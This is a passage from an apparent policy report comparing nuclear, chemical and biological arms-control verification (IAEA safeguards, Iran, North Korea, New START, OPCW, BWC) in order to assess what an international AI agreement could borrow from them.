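Their promise to negotiate has had little effect lately. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Donald Trump said that morning that China had offered to stop building weapons if the United States cut 2,000 of its own, which he called "a hard thing". No inspector or court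 can force either country to take these steps.

### How inspectors check a national programme

Safeguards are the procedures the IAEA uses to check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. A state declares all such material and gives the agency the design of every plant that handles it. It must also run a national accounting system, usually through its nuclear regulator, to collect records from plant operators and send reports to the agency. IAEA inspectors audit this system and check it against their own measurements. A domestic authority does most of the daily monitoring, even in the field where international inspection has gone furthest.

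The accounting resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. Engineers divide each plant into zones, and the operator records what enters and leaves each zone. About once a year the operator measures what is actually there and calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a zone starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and has 108 kg at the end, 2 kg is missing. It may be stuck in the pipes or stolen, or the scales may be slightly wrong. Measurement error becomes serious in a large plant. One that handles 8,000 kg a year with an error of 1 percent can account for its plutonium only to within 80 kg. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between measurements.

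The International Atomic Energy Agency judges how much missing nuclear material matters by a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb after allowing for waste. It also sets a target for how soon inspectors should notice such a loss. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share.

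| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium already separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Unused uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The targets depend on how fast a state could turn each material into a weapon. A government with separated plutonium might need only weeks to make bomb parts, so yearly inspections would be useless. Low-enriched uranium would need months of further work. The models of cooperation describe the same relation between the temptation to cheat and the delay in detecting it, but here there are actual quantities, in kilograms and weeks. For an AI agreement, the equivalent of this conversion time would be the length of an illegal training run.

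When inspectors cannot resolve a discrepancy, the governments on the IAEA's Board of Governors decide whether the state has failed to comply. The Board has 35 member states, and 13 of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The IAEA's Statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but in practice the Board chooses when. It found Iran in breach in June 2025 and postponed the report three times before voting for it in September 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026).

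The Council needs nine votes and no veto to take binding action. If it orders sanctions, each member state has to apply them under its own law. National authorities therefore handle the first and last steps of the system. In between, the international staff supply the evidence and a committee of governments judges it.

### Iraq and the limits of checking declarations

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and for years inspectors found nothing wrong there. About twice a year they visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and checked the material that Iraq had declared. Other buildings on the same site housed secret weapons work, but the inspectors had no right to enter them because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

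After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to admit inspectors anywhere. They uncovered a large programme pursuing more than one method of enriching uranium. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also begun a crash effort to make a single bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards, but had not finished when the wartime bombing started.

Detection failed because the agency could tell whether Iraq's declared figures were correct but had almost no way to tell whether they were complete. Punishment, by contrast, was unusually easy to arrange, because Iraq had just lost a war against a coalition backed by the Council.

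In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol to help inspectors detect undeclared nuclear activity. A state that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the factories that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can ask to visit undeclared sites, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 states now apply the protocol, but each had to consent separately, and states that are hiding nuclear work have little reason to agree. Iran applied it for about two years from late 2003, resumed in 2016 under a nuclear deal, and stopped again in 2021.

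### North Korea, caught early and punished late

North Korea accepted inspections in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all at one time. Chemical analysis of samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors suggested that it had separated plutonium several times over several years. American satellite pictures showed two places where waste from the undeclared work might be stored. Within about a year, the agency had good evidence that the declaration was false, without help from a defector or a war.

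When the agency demanded access to the two sites, North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. The treaty lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, but China opposed sanctions, and the Council took no adequate action, only asking North Korea to reconsider.

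A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's known plutonium plants for eight years, with IAEA staff monitoring them. After the agreement collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, again announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board again referred the case to the UN Security Council the following month. The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, days after North Korea tested a bomb. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that tracked breaches of those sanctions.

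A more powerful inspectorate would have made little difference here. Inspectors with the right to enter any building still need a government to let them in, and they had already found the problem. The great powers did not agree to act on it. The eight-year freeze negotiated by two governments probably held North Korea back more than anything the Council did in that period.

### Iran before and after June 2025

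Iran's case combines both kinds of failure. In the late 1990s, Iran began secret nuclear work that the IAEA did not notice. An exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount, and inspectors then established that Iran had broken its obligations. The Board reported this to the Security Council in 2006. That time the Council acted. It first ordered Iran to halt certain activities, then imposed a series of sanctions.

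In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment and give inspectors much wider access in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, when IAEA reports still showed Iran complying. The agency could certify Iran's compliance but had no means to make the United States keep its commitments. After the US withdrawal, Iran gradually exceeded the limits.

Detection in these years was fairly good, at least at declared sites. Inspectors were in Iranian plants almost every day before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent at 440.9 kg. Roughly 265 kg of that is uranium-235, a little over ten times the significant quantity. This is consistent with the estimate in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting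 Iran to UN Security Council* that the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had spent years investigating. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and at the start of July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to an agency report reproduced on the Iranian news site Tabnak. Iran and the IAEA agreed new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared them void in November. A second war began in February 2026.

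The agency's report of 13 November 2026 shows how much knowledge inspectors lost as a result. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they had visited the Bushehr power station in September and no other site. They could not locate the 440.9 kg or more than eight tonnes of less enriched uranium. They could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, but they did not conclude that it had. They have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Their first visit was planned for the next day, when the bombing began, and the plant's exact location remains unconfirmed, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*.

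On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any new penalty, so action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, as calling the vote "an exercise in futility".

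The older UN sanctions had nevertheless returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany complained of a serious breach. Under the 2015 deal, such a complaint from any member would restore sanctions automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. A veto could block that vote but could not stop the sanctions from returning. Russia and China dispute that the sanctions are valid, and sanctions work only as well as states apply them. Still, this came closer than anything else in nuclear diplomacy to the punishment without a veto that Baruch had asked for, and Russia and China had accepted it in advance for one named country and a limited time.

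Bombing was the harsher punishment, and it also damaged the inspections. Nobody outside Iran can now measure how far the strikes set its programme back, because inspectors cannot get in. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their attacks, The Business Times reports, and argues that it does not owe full access while under threat. The argument suits Iran, but Coe and Vaynman's model also predicts this response from a state that expects its enemies to use inspection results to choose targets. In late November a senior member of Iran's parliament said that bills to leave the NPT had already been drafted, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

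### Rivals who inspected each other

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance without an international agency. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by the middle of 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors from each side counted the other's missiles at declared sites, watched the destruction and returned on short notice, at first up to 20 times a year. American inspectors also lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

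The treaty allowed these inspections for only 13 years, until 2001. After that, each side relied on its national technical means. American intelligence officials later said that Russia had begun flight tests of a banned cruise missile in 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, so as far as the public could tell, detection took several years. Inspectors might not have found the missile any sooner, because they could inspect only declared sites and older missile types.

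Russia said the missile's range was within the rules and accused the United States of breaches of its own. No neutral body existed to settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, citing the missile, though its officials also disliked a ban that left China free to build such weapons.

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile, the host country removed its nose cone and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the shapes under the covers. They could then tell how many warheads the missile carried without seeing how the warheads worked. This procedure is a good practical answer to the fear that inspection reveals too much. The two countries made 328 inspections and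 exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons.

A joint commission handled disputes and could decide only by consensus, so an accused party could veto any finding against itself. Officials resolved many technical disagreements this way, but the arrangement depended on both governments wanting to keep it.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. He promised to respect the treaty's limits anyway, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) describes. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, said that American intelligence could tell on its own whether Russia was keeping its promises, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty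 expires as Trump looks to include China*. But the State Department told Congress in early 2024 that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed below the warhead limit throughout the previous year. Satellite images can reveal the number of missile silos and bombers, but not how many warheads are on each missile.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year but got no formal answer. Thomas DiNanno, an American official, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was now "simply inappropriate" (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). The United States wants China included, and China replies that its arsenal is far smaller. Russia thinks Britain and France should be included too. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months, which would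 have run out in August.

As of late 2026, no binding limit on either country's arsenal remains, and neither side has inspected the other's bases for more than six years. Each still has its satellites, and in February they reopened a channel between their armed forces. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in October that there was no bilateral dialogue on strategic weapons beyond occasional meetings at international events, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. A day after the Shenzhen summit, he also said he saw no basis for early disarmament talks, according to the Russian state outlet RT.

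### How far the comparison with AI holds

Critics of the nuclear analogy, whose objections Hatz collects, say that AI is too different from nuclear weapons to be treated the same way. They argue that AI has uses across the whole economy, consists largely of software that is hard to detect, is developed by private companies, and changes quickly, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, since we can learn from why a nuclear method would fail for AI. That is fair, though it supports studying nuclear history more than it supports creating an IAEA for AI.

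Nuclear technology also generates electricity and treats cancer, so the objection that AI has many uses is weaker than it looks. This overlap between peaceful and military uses was why Lilienthal distrusted inspection. But inspectors can distinguish power station fuel from bomb material by testing a sample, because the fuel usually contains less than 5 percent uranium-235 and a bomb usually about 90 percent. AI is harder to inspect because the same chips can train permitted and forbidden models, so testing a chip would not show which kind it was used for.

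A more serious objection is that AI models can be copied. Material accounting works because plutonium that leaves one room must turn up in another. If an engineer copies a finished model onto a drive, the original stays where it was and an inventory would find nothing missing. Seals and stocktaking can therefore do very little to contain a dangerous model once it exists.

Before and during training, the physical side of AI resembles the nuclear industry. Several works in Hatz's review treat advanced chips as equivalent to bomb material. Very few factories can make them, a chip can only be in one place at a time, and a frontier model needs thousands of them in buildings with huge amounts of electricity and cooling. A government would struggle to hide such a building from satellites. It might hide the chips among many smaller sites, which would make training somewhat slower, or claim that a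 visible data centre was serving customers rather than training a model.

The chip comparison is also weak because compute thresholds would go out of date. Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the agency has used its 8 kg figure for decades. But the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as methods improve. A threshold that caught every dangerous training run this year could miss some a few years later, so somebody would need the authority to revise it often.

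Private companies do much of the work on AI, but this is less of an obstacle. The IAEA has long inspected privately owned plants in countries such as Japan, working through the national regulator. AI governance could divide the work in the same way, without giving the international inspectorate any power over firms.

Hendrycks and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, would rely on threats instead. They suggest that rival states could deter each other from seeking AI dominance if each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Iran has refused to readmit inspectors to its bombed plants, which suggests that this approach would be hard to combine with inspection.

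The hardest difference to get around is who accepts inspection. The IAEA's strictest checks apply to countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, and the leading nuclear powers exempted themselves. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting everyone else. An AI treaty on that model would probably be the easiest to negotiate, but it would leave most frontier models uninspected because American and Chinese laboratories would carry on while inspectors visited other countries.

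For the two leading AI powers, INF and New START are closer precedents than the IAEA. They show that hostile governments can admit each other's inspectors to some of their most secret sites for years without a world regulator, as long as both want the limits to last. But China, the country Washington would most need to negotiate with directly, was party to neither treaty and has never let American inspectors count its missiles.

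## Chemical and biological weapons: one ban with an inspectorate, one without

It is easier to isolate what inspectors contribute by comparing the bans on chemical and biological weapons than by comparing the nuclear treaties, which differ from one another in many ways. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1997. Each bans a whole class of weapons for all its members, with no exemption for great powers, and requires members to write the ban into national law. Nearly every country has joined both, but only the chemical treaty has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

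Both treaties define the banned weapons by their purpose. Under the CWC, almost any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone makes, keeps or uses it to harm people through its toxicity. The treaty also lists particular chemicals, but the lists mainly determine what states must report and what inspectors check. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. Epibatidine is on none of the lists, but the OPCW's Director-General at the time, Fernando Arias, replied that the ban covered it anyway, as he recounts in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). An AI rule that applied only above a compute threshold would not cover systems below it, even if someone built or used them to cause harm.

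### How the chemical ban becomes national law

Article VII of the CWC requires each member to make the banned activities a crime for anyone on its territory and for its own citizens abroad. Each member must also name a national authority, an office that collects reports from companies and deals with the OPCW. In Britain this office is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. It monitors how companies, universities and individuals comply with the Chemical Weapons Act 1996.

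The OPCW counts seven measures that every member needs, even one with no chemical industry. They include definitions, controls on dangerous chemicals, criminal penalties and a national authority. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 130 of the 193 members (67 percent) had laws covering all seven by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had passed no law or not told the OPCW of one. All but one of the 193 had named a national authority. Governments supply this information themselves, and when one does not answer, the OPCW generally keeps its earlier entry. Of the 27 without a reported law, only nine answered in 2025.

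A third of the members lack a complete law for a treaty that hardly any government opposes. Some told the OPCW that they had too few staff or had lost those who knew the subject, which fits Chayes and Chayes' view that states often fail to comply because they lack the capacity. The OPCW reviews draft laws for such countries and pairs their officials with more experienced ones, so it supports national enforcement as well as checking it. The gaps still matter to other countries, because someone who wants to make a nerve agent can look for a country where the law is incomplete.

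A country can also pass a law that is narrower than the treaty, as the US Congress did in 1998. Its implementing act lets the president refuse an inspection he thinks may threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no right to refuse a short-notice inspection that another member has requested. The act also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the United States, while the treaty provides for analysis at approved laboratories in many countries. If a plant's owner will not let inspectors in, officials need a warrant. Other members have had little occasion to test the president's power to refuse, but any of them could cite it to justify a similar exception.

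The Supreme Court then narrowed the act's reach. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had discovered that her husband was the father of a friend's unborn child. She spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, under a definition that closely followed the treaty's. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices voted to overturn her conviction. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant the act to cover a local assault that Pennsylvania could punish on its own. The other three thought the act did cover it, but that Congress had no power to pass a law that broad.

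The ruling did little damage to disarmament, since the treaty was not aimed at attacks by jealous spouses. A year later, a federal appeals court upheld a conviction under the same act for possessing ricin. But the ruling shows that a domestic dispute over the powers of the federal government and the states can decide how far an international rule reaches, without the treaty's other members having any say.

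### Declarations and routine inspections

The CWC groups chemicals by how readily they can be used as weapons. Schedule 1 contains those with few other uses, such as sarin. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with modest industrial uses, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals must report too, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. Each year companies send figures to their national authority, which passes them to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit a selection of the plants and compare the figures with what they find. The OPCW's report on 2024 (2025) gives the following totals.

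| Type of plant | Plants open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

At this pace, inspectors would visit a plant in the last group about once every 32 years on average. The OPCW sensibly concentrates on the most dangerous chemicals, but its inspectors seldom visit most of the industry.

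None of the 200 inspections in 2024 raised what the OPCW calls an uncertainty about compliance, but eleven left issues that needed further attention. In 108, the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations, and at three sites they found that the plant should not have been on the list. Exporting and importing countries both report shipments of listed chemicals, and their reports did not match for 567 of the 807 shipments large enough to require reporting. Differences in customs records could explain many of the mismatches, but any of them could also be a diverted shipment, so someone has to follow up each one.

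The OPCW employs roughly 500 people, and its members approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026. About €33 million of this pays for verification, according to the OPCW's budget decision (2025), which also called on 32 members to pay their overdue contributions. Before the pandemic, inspectors visited 241 industrial sites a year. They visited 80 in 2021 and 200 in 2025. The OPCW planned 210 visits for 2026, but Arias warned in March that travel costs and worsening security might make that impossible.

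Inspectors also watched countries destroy their weapons. By July 2023, when the United States finished, they had verified the destruction of all the most dangerous chemical weapons that eight countries had declared, about 70,500 tonnes. Russia and the United States, which had held most of these weapons, missed the final deadline of 2012. Other members accepted new schedules and asked for regular reports, and both countries completed the work.

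It is uncertain how much of this the inspectorate caused. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990, before the treaty existed, to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Inspectors gave other countries, including those without spy satellites, a reason to believe that the weapons had been destroyed.

### The inspection that nobody requests

Inspectors make routine visits only to declared plants. To look for hidden ones, any CWC member can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. A team can arrive at the border with as little as 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours of the request. The inspected state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the team enters. It can also wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives in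 the country before admitting it to the site, which is enough time to clean a small laboratory but not to move a factory.

On paper, the right to request a challenge inspection is one of the strongest inspection rights in any arms treaty. The OPCW's report records no requests in 2024, and no member had made one in the 27 years before that. Governments have often accused one another of keeping chemical weapons without requesting an inspection, so the lack of requests does not reflect a lack of suspicion. A government that requests an inspection has to reveal some of its intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent and may request an inspection in return. Defenders of the procedure argue that the possibility of an inspection deters cheating, and they may be right.

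The OPCW's staff also cannot start such an investigation themselves. When allegations of chemical attacks arose in Sudan's civil war, Arias told members in March 2026 that he had no authority to act on his own initiative and that the matter was up to them. An AI inspectorate that had to wait for one government to accuse another might also sit idle. Choosing some sites at random would let it visit them without an accusation.

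### Syria

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By mid-2014 a multinational operation had taken the declared chemicals out of the country for destruction.

The OPCW never accepted the declaration as complete. Its experts raised 26 issues, and under their questioning Syria amended the declaration 20 times. The amendments added a production plant, four research sites and work on six more chemical agents. By the end of 2024 the experts had resolved only seven of the issues. They had good reason to think Syria was hiding weapons but did not know where.

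Syrian forces went on using poison gas. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW found them responsible for several attacks before its mandate ended in 2017, when Russia vetoed an extension. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation itself identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. Russia objected but could not block the decision, because no member has a veto at the OPCW. The team set up to do this work had no access to the attack sites while Bashar al-Assad remained in power. Its fifth report, published in January 2026, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016.

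Punishment came mainly from individual governments. The United States fired missiles at Syria in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions over chemical weapons. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first such penalty for any member. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* describes the suspension as largely symbolic.

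Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened sites that inspectors had been unable to enter. In May 2026 they found a large cache of undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type that struck Ghouta (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Some of the aerial bombs matched those used in two attacks in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first declared chemical weapons that Syria had destroyed under verification since 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

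The search remains difficult even though the Syrian government wants to help. More than 100 other places may have had some role in the programme. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. When they arrived, Syrian officials said the cylinders were gone and they did not know where. The next day the authorities said the cylinders had left the base in December, reportedly for destruction at a local scrapyard. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration would ever be possible.

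The inspectors were right to doubt Syria for more than a decade, and their records gave other governments reason to distrust it. But like the IAEA's inspectors in North Korea, they could not force their way into hidden sites. A supranational agency could not have done so either without an army.

### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018 a nerve agent on a door handle in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the same poison. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret.

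Britain identified the chemical, blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to check its analysis. Inspectors collected their own samples, sent them to independent laboratories and confirmed the British finding. They did not say who had made or used the poison, because that was outside their task. More than 20 countries expelled over 150 Russian officials, and Western governments imposed sanctions. Russia denied any involvement. The OPCW had verified the destruction of Russia's last declared chemical weapons less than six months before the attack, but its verification had not covered any weapons that Russia had not declared.

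Navalny first fell ill from poison in 2020, on a flight from Siberia. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok agent, and the OPCW confirmed it at Germany's request. The European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on six Russian officials and a research institute. The following year 45 countries put formal questions to Russia under the CWC, but none requested a challenge inspection. In 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council.

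In both cases the OPCW's main contribution was an independent answer to the technical question of what the poison was. Russia could still deny responsibility, but other countries did not have to rely on a British or German laboratory's findings. The members also revised their rules fairly quickly. In November 2019, 20 months after Salisbury, they agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change ever made to the lists.

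### A biological ban without inspectors

According to CBW Events, a reporting service that follows the negotiations, Article IV of the BWC requires each member to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development and possession of biological weapons. Members decide which measures are necessary. They do not have to name a national authority, declare their laboratories or admit inspectors. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has required all states to have laws against proliferation to terrorists and other private groups, but it did not give the BWC an inspectorate.

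A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Russia made the first formal complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Few governments found the accusation credible, but any of the five permanent members could also veto an investigation into a well-founded complaint against it.

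The treaty's only permanent staff work in an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which members created in 2006 with three posts and later expanded to four. The unit organises meetings and collects yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on high-security laboratories, defensive research and unusual disease outbreaks. Members agreed in the 1980s that every state should file these reports, but for many years fewer than half did, and recently a little over half have. The unit has no authority to check whether the reports are true.

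### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and was one of three governments, with the United States and Britain, that kept the treaty's official texts. In about 1973 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make medicines and vaccines, and used it to expand a weapons programme that the armed forces had run since the 1920s. At its height in the 1980s, the whole programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at several dozen sites, working on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In wartime, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in several months.

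Outsiders got one strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said in 1980 that it suspected a weapons accident, but it could not prove this, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. If the BWC had provided for investigations, a team could have mapped where the victims lived and worked. American and Russian scientists made such a map in 1992 and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

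The proof came from people inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the network. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four of its sites. Their hosts lied and kept some rooms closed, but the visitors saw enough, including equipment for testing explosive devices, to conclude that the work was for weapons. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Later that year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States and gave a fuller account.

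The breach was thus detected about 14 years after the treaty took effect, and it lasted at least 17 years. No government punished Moscow in any serious way. Britain and the United States kept the matter fairly quiet while they pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, whose other reforms they wanted to succeed. In September 1992 the two countries and Russia agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years because they could not agree on the terms of access to military laboratories. Russia has never opened its main military laboratories, and the American government maintains that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

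Inspectors with the OPCW's powers might not have found the Soviet weapons. Biopreparat had civilian cover stories for its work, and the Soviet government would have had weeks to prepare for a routine visit. Iraq offers some evidence that inspectors can uncover hidden biological weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors with the right to go anywhere found that Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria. Under this pressure, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only after a senior official defected that August. The inspectors succeeded, but they needed four years and were working in a defeated country.

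### The protocol of 2001 and the talks since

The Soviet and Iraqi revelations persuaded many governments that the BWC needed inspectors. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol to provide for inspections, and by 2001 the chairman had produced a text of about 210 pages. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants. A small new organisation would have visited some of these at random, and could have investigated suspected breaches when a member asked.

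In July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said that no redrafting would save it. American officials argued that the visits were too weak to catch a cheat, who could hide weapons work in a legitimate laboratory, yet intrusive enough to expose trade secrets and research on defences against biological attack. Coe and Vaynman's model describes this trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets. Wasil and colleagues also single out the worry about proprietary information, and American drug companies had lobbied against the visits.

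Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder and that chemical companies had adapted to inspections. Their case was reasonable, but the protocol had other opponents. Some developing countries wanted looser export controls on biotechnology in return, and Western governments refused. The remaining members could have adopted the protocol without the United States but chose not to.

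For two decades, members of the Biological Weapons Convention mostly exchanged views at annual meetings. In 2022 they set up a working group on seven topics, one of which is compliance and verification. The group met for its ninth session in August 2026, according to CBW Events (2026). Delegates approved draft recommendations that same year, subject to their governments' agreement, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention*. The study concentrates on help for countries that suffer a biological attack, which governments can agree on without opening their laboratories to inspectors. Decisions need consensus, so one reluctant member can hold up any stronger measure.

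In September 2025, Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", as Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump* reports. In the same week, Kratsios told the Security Council that Washington rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. These positions are compatible, since Trump proposed using AI to check a weapons treaty, while Kratsios was talking about rules for AI itself. But Trump did not say whose data the system would examine or who would run it, and a year later the treaty still had no verification system.

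Such software could compare scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images to flag laboratories that looked unusual. It could not tell what was growing inside a fermenter, so someone would still have to visit, and that would require the access that the United States refused in 2001. Other governments would also need to examine the software before they trusted an accusation based on it.

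### How far the weapons explain the difference

Chemical and biological weapons differ too much for these histories to show that inspectors made the chemical ban work or that their absence ruined the biological one. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to affect a battle, and soldiers with masks and suits can survive it, so governments with modern conventional weapons gave up little by destroying their stocks. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the CWC may have been a fairly shallow treaty for its largest members.

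Biological weapons are also much easier to hide. A vial of bacteria can grow into a large stock in days, so the OPCW's method of weighing and counting is nearly useless against them. Vaccine research uses the same microbes and often the same equipment as weapons work, and staff can sterilise a fermenter before a visitor arrives. Governments may have left the BWC without inspectors partly because they expected inspection to fail. If so, adding an inspectorate would achieve less than the OPCW's record suggests.

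The dates matter too, because governments wrote the BWC in the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union still refused to admit foreign inspectors, and finished the CWC after the Cold War. The comparison also omits undiscovered breaches, which are probably more common under a treaty without inspectors.

Companies' attitudes also differed, and this difference depends less on the technology. American chemical manufacturers helped design the CWC's inspections and supported its ratification, while drug companies opposed visits under the biological protocol because a stolen microbe or production method could be worth a fortune. Frontier AI laboratories resemble the drug companies more than the chemical manufacturers in this respect.

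## Agreements enforced by national authorities under outside pressure

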